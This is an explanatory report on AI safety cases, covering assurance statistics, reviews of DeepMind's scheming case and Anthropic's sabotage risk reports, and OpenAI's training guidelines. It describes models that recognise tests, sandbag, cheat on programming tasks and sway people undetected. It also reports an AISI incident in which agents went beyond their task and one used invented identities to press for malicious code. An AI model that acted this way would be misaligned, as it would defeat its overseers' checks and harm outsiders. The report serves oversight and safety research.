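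For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby think the necessary knowledge is currently out of reach, because a model's behaviour comes from training and developers cannot inspect its workings in enough detail. They recommend relying on the model less and surrounding it with simpler safeguards that engineers can check by ordinary methods. The hospital could use a short conventional program to compare each summary with the allergy list in the patient's record. If the program caught 99% of the model's omissions, the bound of 300 missed allergies would fall to three. The calculation fails if the program is especially likely to miss the same allergies as the model, for example because the list is out of date.

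### Would an unsafe model also pass?

A clean result is strong evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would probably have produced a different one. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of the result if the system is safe, divided by the probability of the same result if the system is unsafe. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the odds of safety before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

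Suppose a safe model would pass a certain suite 95% of the time, and an unsafe one would pass it 50% of the time. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. Someone who began with even odds, 1 to 1, should move to 1.9 to 1 after a pass, which is a probability of only about 66%. The result depends heavily on how often an unsafe model would get through:

| Chance that an unsafe model passes | Probability that the model is safe, given a pass |
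|---|---|
| 95% | 50% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 1% | 99% |

The first row describes a test with no value, since safe and unsafe models pass it equally often. A developer that reports only how well its model did leaves out something else a reviewer needs, which is how often an unsafe model would pass. To estimate this, testers could deliberately build a model with the dangerous trait and see whether the test suite detects it.

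Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a larger example with invented numbers, in which both the software and the procedure that marks its tests may be faulty. Correct software passes 98.5% of the time, but faulty software also passes 33% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the software is correct is 99.5%, but it was already 98.5% before the test. Had it started at 50%, a pass would have raised it only to 75%. Bloomfield and Rushby then require the specification to be easy to test against, which makes the marking more reliable. Faulty software now passes 13% of the time, and a pass would raise the probability from 50% to 88%. Improving the marking helps the developer more than repeating the same flawed procedure would.

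#### Models that recognise a test

Repetition normally makes weak evidence strong. Ten independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.9, have a combined ratio of more than 600, which would raise a probability of 50% to 99.8%. This does not hold if the model can tell that it is in a test.

If half of the unsafe models a company might produce would recognise every test in the suite and behave well throughout, an unsafe model has at least a 50% chance of passing them all, however many tests the company runs. If the company starts from even odds that its model is safe, these tests can never make it more than 67% confident. Ten thousand clean tests would justify little more confidence than a handful, because they all share the same weakness.

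This affects two of the main kinds of AI safety argument. An inability argument relies on low test scores, which a model could produce by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Good behaviour is the evidence for a trustworthiness argument, but a model might behave well only when it expects to be watched. This is less of a concern for the hospital, since a model has no obvious reason to report allergies in tests and omit them afterwards.

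In December 2026, AISI reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also described more signs that the model recognized when it was under evaluation. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. But if a model voiced suspicion in 96% of 10,000 tests, only the other 400 would show how it behaves when it voices none. The upper bound on the failure rate from those 400 tests is 0.75%, 25 times as high as the bound from the full set. Even this assumes that the model mentions every suspicion it has.

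Evaluators can try to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, or compare a model's behaviour when its output does and does not mention that it may be being tested. They can also train the model further to draw out hidden abilities, as the cyber template proposes. Each method lowers the chance that an unsafe model would pass, but nobody can yet say by how much, so a reviewer has no reliable figure for the ratio's denominator.

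### How doubts add up

An argument that needs five independent claims to be true, each 95% likely, has only about a 77% chance of holding. Real claims are seldom independent, because several may depend on the same team, budget or test suite. Even without independence, the chance that at least one of the five is false is at most the sum of the individual doubts, 25%, so confidence in the whole argument is at least 75%.

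Confidence is at its floor of 75% when no two claims can be false together. At the other extreme, if all five claims must be true or false together, confidence is 95%. The floor holds however the claims are related, as Bloomfield and Rushby's later summary of the formulas shows, so Barrett and colleagues are mistaken in listing independence as an assumption behind it.

Barrett and colleagues applied both calculations to an expanded part of the cyber template, the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of attack and take its system offline within seven days. The argument has seven uncertain parts. Three concern the evidence for detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the system down, three concern the assumptions that connect this evidence to the claims, and the last is that no delays occur between the steps. Multiplying illustrative probabilities for these parts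 gave a confidence of about 20%, while adding up the doubts gave a lower bound of zero. For overall confidence to reach 95%, each part would need to be about 99.3% certain.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could achieve this for claims about future attacks. The fragment is also only a small piece of a full case. If an argument depended on 100 independent parts, each 99.3% certain, overall confidence would be about 50%.

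Doubt about the argument can also outweigh the risk that the argument describes. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two by weighting the risk if the argument is right and the risk if it is wrong. Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million per year and is 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the chance is one in a thousand. The overall risk is:

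0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00005

The overall risk is about one in 20,000, or 50 times the safety case's estimate of one in a million. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so the developer would gain little by refining that estimate.

#### Can a formula measure confidence?

Researchers have proposed more elaborate formulas for turning the doubts in a safety case into one number. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques for NASA. The inventors had usually supported them with an example that gave a plausible answer, and seldom with an experiment or a study of past cases. When Graydon and Holloway changed the inputs, nine of the twelve techniques gave implausible results.

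Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce some of these counterexamples. In one, a system is safe if engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. In another, one claim has a confidence of 95% and a second has 50%, for an average of 72.5%. A company could raise that average to 91% without any new evidence by redrawing its diagram to split the first claim into ten smaller ones, each still at 95%.

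Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to deploy a critical system. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a number should come last. In their method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), reviewers search for defeaters and check the logic before they estimate any probabilities, so they would reject an argument that rested on a hopelessly incomplete hazard list. Bloomfield and Rushby also no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts as a general rule. They choose a formula according to how the claims support the conclusion. For three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, the choice makes a large difference:

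| How the claims support the conclusion | Overall confidence |
|---|---|
| All three must be true, with no assumption about how they are related | At least 55% |
| All three must be true, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the risk | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion by a different, independent route | 99.7% |

The reply deals with the counterexamples better than with the demand for validation. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the new method with worked examples, as the earlier inventors did, and report no trial in which using its numbers improved decisions. They present it as a supplement to logical review, for comparing arguments and finding weak points, which is a reasonable use. But a developer that claimed 99.7% confidence in its model would have to justify its choice of formula before anyone considered the evidence.

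Barrett and colleagues also found the exercise more useful than its result. They accept that a trustworthy figure is hard to obtain, but think that trying to produce one improves a safety case. They make several proposals:

- **Appoint challengers.** People inside the company who did not write the case should look for flaws in it, and then outsiders should do the same. The writers want to show that the system is safe, so others need the opposite goal.
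- **Use language models as a panel.** In a Delphi exercise, experts estimate a probability, compare their reasoning and revise their answers. Barrett and colleagues give the experts' role to language models, so that others can rerun the exercise and read the reasoning.
- **Rank the defeaters.** Developers should begin with those that are likely to prove correct, would do the most damage to the argument and take little work to investigate.
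- **Show confidence visually.** Executives who decide on a release may have little technical training, and a diagram can show them where the main doubts lie.

The ranking responds to a gap that Goemans and colleagues had noticed in their own template. It brings a fatal objection to light sooner, but developers still have to deal with the remaining defeaters, since under Assurance 2.0 a single unresolved one leaves every claim above it unsupported. The panel is less convincing, because its answers can be consistent but wrong, and models trained on similar text may share misconceptions about a new kind of attack.

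### Varied evidence and records of development

Confidence grows faster when a developer adds a different kind of evidence than when it adds more of the same. New evidence helps most when, even given the earlier evidence, it would be unlikely if the claim were false. If a model has passed 10,000 tests on notes from one ward, it will probably pass another 1,000 from the same ward whether or not it is safe elsewhere. It would be more informative if the model passed tests on notes from a different hospital, or if doctors checking its summaries during a supervised trial found no problems.

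In Bloomfield and Rushby's example from ordinary software, engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, and 90% confident from a tool that analyses the code without running it. If the two methods fail independently, the combined doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

The difficulty is again independence. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the engineers are only 90% sure the methods are different enough, and they multiply the combined confidence by that figure to get about 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, although favourable evidence should not reduce confidence. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's own rule for evidence that overlaps completely, the answer would be 95%. Graydon and Holloway looked for implausible results of this kind, and this one supports their view that such formulas need testing.

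A benchmark, a team of hired attackers and a simulated workplace share a weakness as sources of evidence about a frontier model if the model can recognise all three as tests. A developer therefore cannot multiply their chances of being wrong as if they were independent. Monitoring real use and studying the model's internal workings depend less on whether it has noticed a test. These methods have weaknesses too, but a developer needs a second source whose weaknesses differ from those of the first.

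Process evidence, which concerns how people built and managed the system, is another source that does not depend on test behaviour. It can show whether test results mean what they appear to mean. Records can establish that the company released the same version it tested and that the test questions stayed out of the training data. They can also reveal whether a team ran twenty test suites and reported only the one the model passed. If the records show that developers kept adjusting a model until it passed a particular suite, reviewers should give that pass less weight, because an unsafe model could have passed the same way.

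Good records also supply some of the prior confidence that aircraft engineers rely on, but how much is hard to say, even in older industries. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that there was little hard evidence about how well recommended practices worked, and that nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. Users of IEC 61508 disagreed about what following its practices for a given integrity level showed about the finished system's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini argue that such practices support the claim that a system has no faults, but do not directly support a particular failure rate.

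A frontier developer has even less evidence to rely on, because its methods are newer and change with each model. Its training records might show that nobody deliberately rewarded the model for deceiving testers, but the model could still have learned to do so.

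## What have outside reviews of AI safety arguments found?

The most detailed published reviews concern safety arguments by Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A team of six examined a DeepMind safety case, working mainly from public documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports using confidential information from the company.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

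In 2025, DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticises the argument. The safety case's top claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in a given deployment even if it was misaligned, meaning that it had the wrong aims. Because this is an inability argument, DeepMind did not have to show that the model's aims were good, which would have been harder.

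The argument has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. Situational awareness includes knowing facts about itself and its deployment, and using them to get what it wants.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind supported the first branch with research literature and an analogy to employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed at sabotage. For the second branch, it gave the model five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and the model generally did poorly on them.

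### How Assurance 2.0 works

The reviewers used *Assurance 2.0*, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the six, had developed with John Rushby. It is meant mainly to counter confirmation bias, the tendency of authors to interpret evidence in favour of their own conclusion. Outside reviewers can correct for this bias, but they usually get involved late, so Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to look for objections at every step.

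Authors begin with a precise top claim and a description of the system. Each step below that claim should be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. This often requires a "side claim". For example, an argument that relies on engineers having controlled every hazard on a list needs a side claim, supported by its own evidence, that the list is complete. Authors who cannot make a step deductive have to acknowledge the gap.

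Some steps rely on a general theory, such as an account of what makes a test procedure sound. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing the theory out separately so that others can check and reuse it.

As with the likelihood ratio, reviewers weigh evidence by whether it would be less likely if the claim were false. Suppose engineers checked their procedure for marking tests on the previous version of a system. This sounds reassuring, but if the requirements have since changed, the old check reveals nothing about how well the procedure handles the new ones. One measure of the strength of evidence E for a claim C is:

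[P(E if C is true) − P(E if C is false)] / [P(E if C is true) + P(E if C is false)]

The result is 0 when the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and 1 when the evidence could not occur if the claim were false. For the earlier test suite, which safe models pass 95% of the time, a pass scores 0.31 if unsafe models pass half the time and 0.98 if they pass 1% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer a verbal judgement to a number.

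An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not support the claim, which might still be true, while a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. In the earlier example of a library's wet steps, finding that the grip test used the wrong kind of shoe would undercut the safety claim, and a visitor's broken ankle would rebut it. For each defeater, whoever writes the safety case must show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, or consciously accept the remaining doubt.

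A separate team can also write a counter-case, which argues for the opposite of the top claim. This is easier than writing the original case because one strong defeater may be enough.

The six reviewers of DeepMind's case each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They first read it independently and wrote down their doubts, to avoid adopting each other's views. DeepMind clarified the meaning of the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

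### A claim too vague to check

The top claim rules out "severe harm", but the safety case never defines it. Elsewhere, DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents that would "significantly harm humanity", and said that society should decide where the threshold lies. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reply that without a consensus on the threshold, a developer must at least state how much harm its argument covers. So that they could continue, they defined severe harm themselves as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

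The setting is also unclear. DeepMind says the case applies to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. If Google's engineers use the model to work on Android or Chrome, a mistake could affect billions of people, so the case would need much stronger evidence than one for a research tool.

Most of DeepMind's text is about harm through scheming, but the top claim covers any severe harm by a misaligned model. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. If so, this is partly a control argument, because it depends on how well people supervise the model as well as on what the model cannot do. DeepMind would then have to describe the oversight and show that it works.

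The case also does not specify what counts as the system. The reviewers wrote their own description of a typical deployment, with eleven components, including the people who assign and review tasks, the software that assembles prompts, the model's memory, its tools and the safety monitors. DeepMind's tests mainly examined the language model. The other components can supply abilities that the model lacks by itself. For example, a prompt might contain facts about the company's computers that the model could not have discovered, and a memory system might collect more of them over many sessions.

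This possibility weakens the first branch, because a model would need less situational awareness of its own. It also explains why the reviewers object to the second branch, which requires DeepMind to show only that the model lacks one of the two abilities. They want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both. DeepMind's logic is valid, since a model that needs two abilities and has only one will fail. Showing that both are missing would add a margin of safety in case one of them turned out to be unnecessary. But the margin could be small, because a model that deliberately failed the tests would appear to lack both.

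### Do accidents refute a claim about concealment?

The first branch relies on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" in support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with the analogy to employees. They offer two accidents as counterexamples:

- On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers around the world.
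- On 1 August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

Both cases were accidents, so nobody had to be good at hiding anything. If DeepMind's premise covers every kind of harm, one sufficiently serious accident refutes it. But the premise has to support a conclusion about a model that deliberately works against its overseers, and accidents are weaker evidence about that. Engineers make a vast number of software changes, and a few dangerous ones get through by chance. A saboteur would have to find such a change deliberately and get it past tests and colleagues, and the accidents don't show how much skill that takes.

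They show that one bad change can cause enormous damage before anyone stops it. A saboteur who found a similar weakness would not need to stay hidden for long and might pass the change off as a mistake. This is a good reason to doubt that a saboteur would need to be as stealthy as the best humans, though it doesn't establish how much less stealth would be enough.

The size of the losses is another difficulty. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The reviewers put losses from the CrowdStrike accident at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, but the headline of the news report they cite gives only an upper estimate, "up to £2.3bn". DeepMind could also argue that neither accident significantly harmed humanity.

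The more relevant example of Société Générale appears only briefly, in an appendix. The French bank lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader concealed huge unauthorised positions. This was deliberate deception under ordinary oversight, and the loss was well above the reviewers' threshold. DeepMind might reply that the trader was exceptionally good at concealment, but it would first have to define "top human-level", another term the safety case leaves vague.

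### What the tests support

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues judged separately whether the tests measured the right ability, whether the model did poorly on them, and whether this showed that the model would lack the ability in use:

| Claim | Support for the stealth claim | Support for the awareness claim |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the relevant ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model did poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
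| The model lacks the ability that would matter in deployment | Weak | Weak |

Nine of the eleven awareness tests measured much the same skill, and the other two each measured a different one, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model that understood its situation could still fail because it was bad at using tools or gave up too soon. Most of the tests ran in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up over time.

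Only two of the five stealth tests provided substantial support for DeepMind's claim. The reviewers are inconsistent about two others, treating the results as nearly uninformative about stealth in one appendix and as weak evidence against the claim in another.

The reviewers gave no numerical scores because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The exercise made the two people who weighed the evidence examine it from different angles, but they did not find its results directly useful. They recommend the exercise only if time permits.

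### The three counter-cases

In the first counter-case, the reviewers argue that DeepMind's tests cannot establish the model's inability. One reason is sandbagging. A model that understood it was being tested for situational awareness could fail on purpose, and DeepMind would take the failure as evidence that it had no such awareness. DeepMind acknowledges this limitation, but the reviewers found no measures against it. They ask for proof that sandbagging did not occur, which no developer could currently provide. It would be more reasonable to ask for a serious attempt to draw out hidden abilities, for example by training the model further on similar tasks.

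The second counter-case challenges the reliance on human oversight. AI systems can work faster than people and produce more than anyone can review, and many copies may share the same fault. Human overseers may also trust a system too much or tire of false alarms. In one of DeepMind's own experiments, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. If models help write the software that monitors later models, they may also weaken the oversight the argument depends on.

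This is the most damaging of the three because a model would need exceptional stealth only if the oversight premise holds. If that premise is false, weak performance on the stealth tests no longer shows that the model is safe.

The third counter-case concerns evidence about the company. Test results for one version may not apply after an update, and a model with access to the testing software might be able to alter it. The safety case also contains no evidence that anyone has the authority to resist commercial pressure, or that the people who run the tests are competent. These are serious omissions from a public safety case. However, DeepMind may have unpublished procedures, so the counter-case identifies what a reviewer should ask for but gives little indication of how well the company is run.

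*Assurance 2.0* originally defined a counter-case as an argument that the top claim is false. In these three counter-cases, the reviewers argue only that DeepMind has not established the top claim, which is easier to show. They state that they are not trying to prove that severe harm will occur.

### How fair was the criticism?

DeepMind's case was unusually open. DeepMind set out its argument in a diagram, published its tests and listed reasons the argument might be wrong, known as defeaters. It had already identified 10 of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list, including the possibility that companies will supervise AI less closely than they supervise employees. DeepMind considered these defeaters important but expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. The reviewers object that it neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

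It is also unclear whether DeepMind meant the case to support a decision. DeepMind cited the case in the information it published with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision. If it was a research exercise, it is unfair to fault it for lacking a hazard log or a named setting, which most sketches also lack. The objections to the oversight premise and the tests would still stand, because they concern the reasoning. The reviewers consider the gaps typical of the field.

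The review is better evidence that outsiders can find important problems than that Assurance 2.0 is the best way to find them. Team members, especially the more experienced ones, noticed many of the problems when they first read the case. The reviewers did not compare Assurance 2.0 with a simpler method, and one of them had helped invent it. They also acknowledge that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before doing more work.

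### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's first review

METR's reviews were more of a dialogue. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR, as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy.

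The argument covered nine ways Claude Opus 4 might do such harm, including sabotaging safety research and corrupting the training data of a later model. It also included the general claims that the model was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the overall conclusion but questioned the second claim. A model might need complex reasoning to carry out an elaborate plot, but not to recognise a test or avoid mentioning a bad motive. It might have learned to do both during training without writing its reasons down. METR therefore thought Anthropic was too confident that its alignment tests, which look for misaligned behaviour, would have revealed a problem.

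The review also led Anthropic to correct a factual error that no one could have found from the original report alone. METR had asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about training pressure on the model's written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out, and a monitor that reads the reasoning will miss them. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

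METR's earlier draft listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. The drop partly reflects Anthropic's improvements, but the published version also included some new issues, so the drop does not equal the number of issues Anthropic resolved.

### Agreement for other reasons

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Their two major objections were that the alignment tests might have missed bad behaviour and that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities.

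While measuring how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete, METR found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with 5 for the previous version, though it had not tested or checked the two models in the same way. In a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Anthropic's alignment tests had not caught some of the model's misbehaviour and might have missed something worse, although cheating on a programming task is much less serious than plotting a catastrophe. METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests.

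On the second point, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three employees initially thought this likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

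METR revisited the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). This time Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct result was 15 negative answers and one missing answer. METR had not noticed this in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their minds. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

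A more basic fault was that the survey's lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 employees who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as 16 who put it at zero. Employees also learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold. METR thought this might encourage reassuring answers. METR added that AI could greatly speed up research, and so create much of the same danger, before it could replace researchers completely.

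METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it wrote in the original version of the May review that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone (METR, 2026). It relied partly on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. In March, several weeks of public use had also made METR more confident.

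This kind of evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so METR's agreement supports the conclusion about Opus 4.6 much more than it supports the argument available on release day. A company that treated the agreement as approval of its reasoning could use equally weak reasoning for a more capable model, without months of safe use to make up for the weakness.

### Later reviews and the limits on publication

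Anthropic's next full risk report, published in August 2026, raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that filters misuse. The gap led Anthropic to revise its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks. METR had not reviewed the sections on those risks in the February report, and outside approval of one part of a report provides no assurance about the rest.

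Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their examination of the August report as relatively lightweight. METR had more access for the part about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That disagreement matters even when the risk is low, because an early warning is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high.

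METR published the November review together with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The conditions had varied considerably from one review to the next:

| Review | What METR could examine | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, calls with staff | Checked for confidential information and changed nothing |
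| METR, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto; METR made one minor point less specific |
| METR, May 2026 | Survey questions, internal review, some monitoring results | Could redact or veto; made no redactions |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Could redact or veto; made no redactions |
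| METR, November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic said the November redactions protected information that could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected important evidence. But readers could no longer check how METR had reached those conclusions, so they had to take more on trust as METR learned more about the company. This problem may get worse, because in October Anthropic had begun giving a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access".

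The earlier reviews had a milder version of the same problem. In March, METR dropped or downgraded several objections because of private messages from Anthropic. One objection concerned software that scanned the model's training tasks for incentives to seek power, which had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic told METR that people had done a basic check of those tasks and found nothing more worrying in them than in the rest. This may be a good answer, but other experts could not examine it.

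METR has also begun to write its own risk assessments instead of only responding to a company's argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This makes METR less dependent on a developer's choice of what to discuss, although it still needs the developers' cooperation.

### Two standards of review

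METR and DeepMind's reviewers would treat the same flaw differently. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is likely to change the main conclusion. A "significant" issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not change the conclusion. In March and May, METR found several significant issues and no critical ones. By contrast, under Assurance 2.0, a safety case with an unresolved defeater (a reason to doubt the argument) is incomplete, even if the reviewer thinks the system is probably safe.

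Suppose a model might have recognised that its alignment was being tested. METR can say that this weakens the evidence from those tests, but still agree that the risk is low because the model is not capable enough to do much damage. An Assurance 2.0 reviewer would want the developer to add the claim about limited capability to the argument, support it, and state how much doubt remained.

METR's standard is more useful to someone who wants an informed opinion on current risk. The stricter standard suits a release decision better, because it shows what must remain true for the decision to stay sound. It is also slower, and a reviewer could use it to reject almost any current AI safety case, including one for a harmless model. Reviewers would do best to use both, judging separately whether the system is safe enough and whether the developer has shown that it is.

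### Can language models do the reviewing?

DeepMind's reviewers needed four person-months for one round of review of a single published argument. Full safety cases are much longer. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention an air traffic control safety case that can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help human reviewers. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and used these to write prompts. Four models then reviewed GSN diagrams from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 performed best, followed by GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind them. The models identified some real weaknesses, but they sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues conclude that models can assist human reviewers but cannot yet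 replace them.

All four models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. The choice of measures is a more lasting concern. The researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but a review can do well on all three and still miss the most important flaw. A more direct test would be to plant known faults in safety cases and count how many a model finds.

Other researchers use formal logic. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) applies a reasoning program to safety cases written in the Assurance 2.0 style. Such a program can check whether a safety case's conclusions follow from its stated premises, but it cannot discover a relevant fact that the case leaves out.

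Human reviewers found that DeepMind attached evidence to claims without explaining the connection, a fault that a language model could probably have noticed too. METR found out by asking that one employee had never answered the survey question, which a language model could not have learned from Anthropic's report alone.

An AI reviewer may share the weaknesses of the system it examines, especially if both come from the same company. METR recommended that Anthropic use several different models for important checks, such as scanning training tasks for dangerous incentives, and have people verify the results.

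## How is a safety case kept valid through training, release and updates?

A safety case depends on assumptions about the model, its tools, its users and the outside world, any of which can become false after reviewers approve the case. The case must also cover the time before release, because a model can do harm while its developer is training it, testing it or using it internally. In July 2026, for example, AI agents tried to attack outside people and organisations during tests at AISI.

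### An outdated judgement at AISI

AISI was testing AI agents on security challenges in simulated networks. To find out what a capable attacker could achieve, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

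AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The judgement may well have been right when AISI made it, but it stayed in force because nothing required anyone to review it. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had been unclear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

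The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. Security staff noticed it three days later, on 28 July, through general monitoring of network traffic, and AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert.

AISI then took an hour to pause its highest-risk cyber tests and about two months to restart testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design, and could resume most of its testing. The precautions will still matter for newer models, because in September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

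A safety case for public release would have been little help here, because the agents ran at an outside organisation in configurations that the public cannot buy. The tests would have needed a separate argument that they were safe.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

That summer, while reconsidering its internal risks, OpenAI also paused training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards.

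OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. The company wants developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star". It considers the rigour of aviation or nuclear power difficult to match because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A company could therefore follow the guidelines and still lack what those industries would call a safety case.

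*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for a Chinese business news site, describes the three parts of the guidelines in detail. The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should check training data, fix tasks that reward cheating, and watch for models that change their behaviour when they recognise a test. They should keep attacking their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and store unalterable records of agents' actions. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically.

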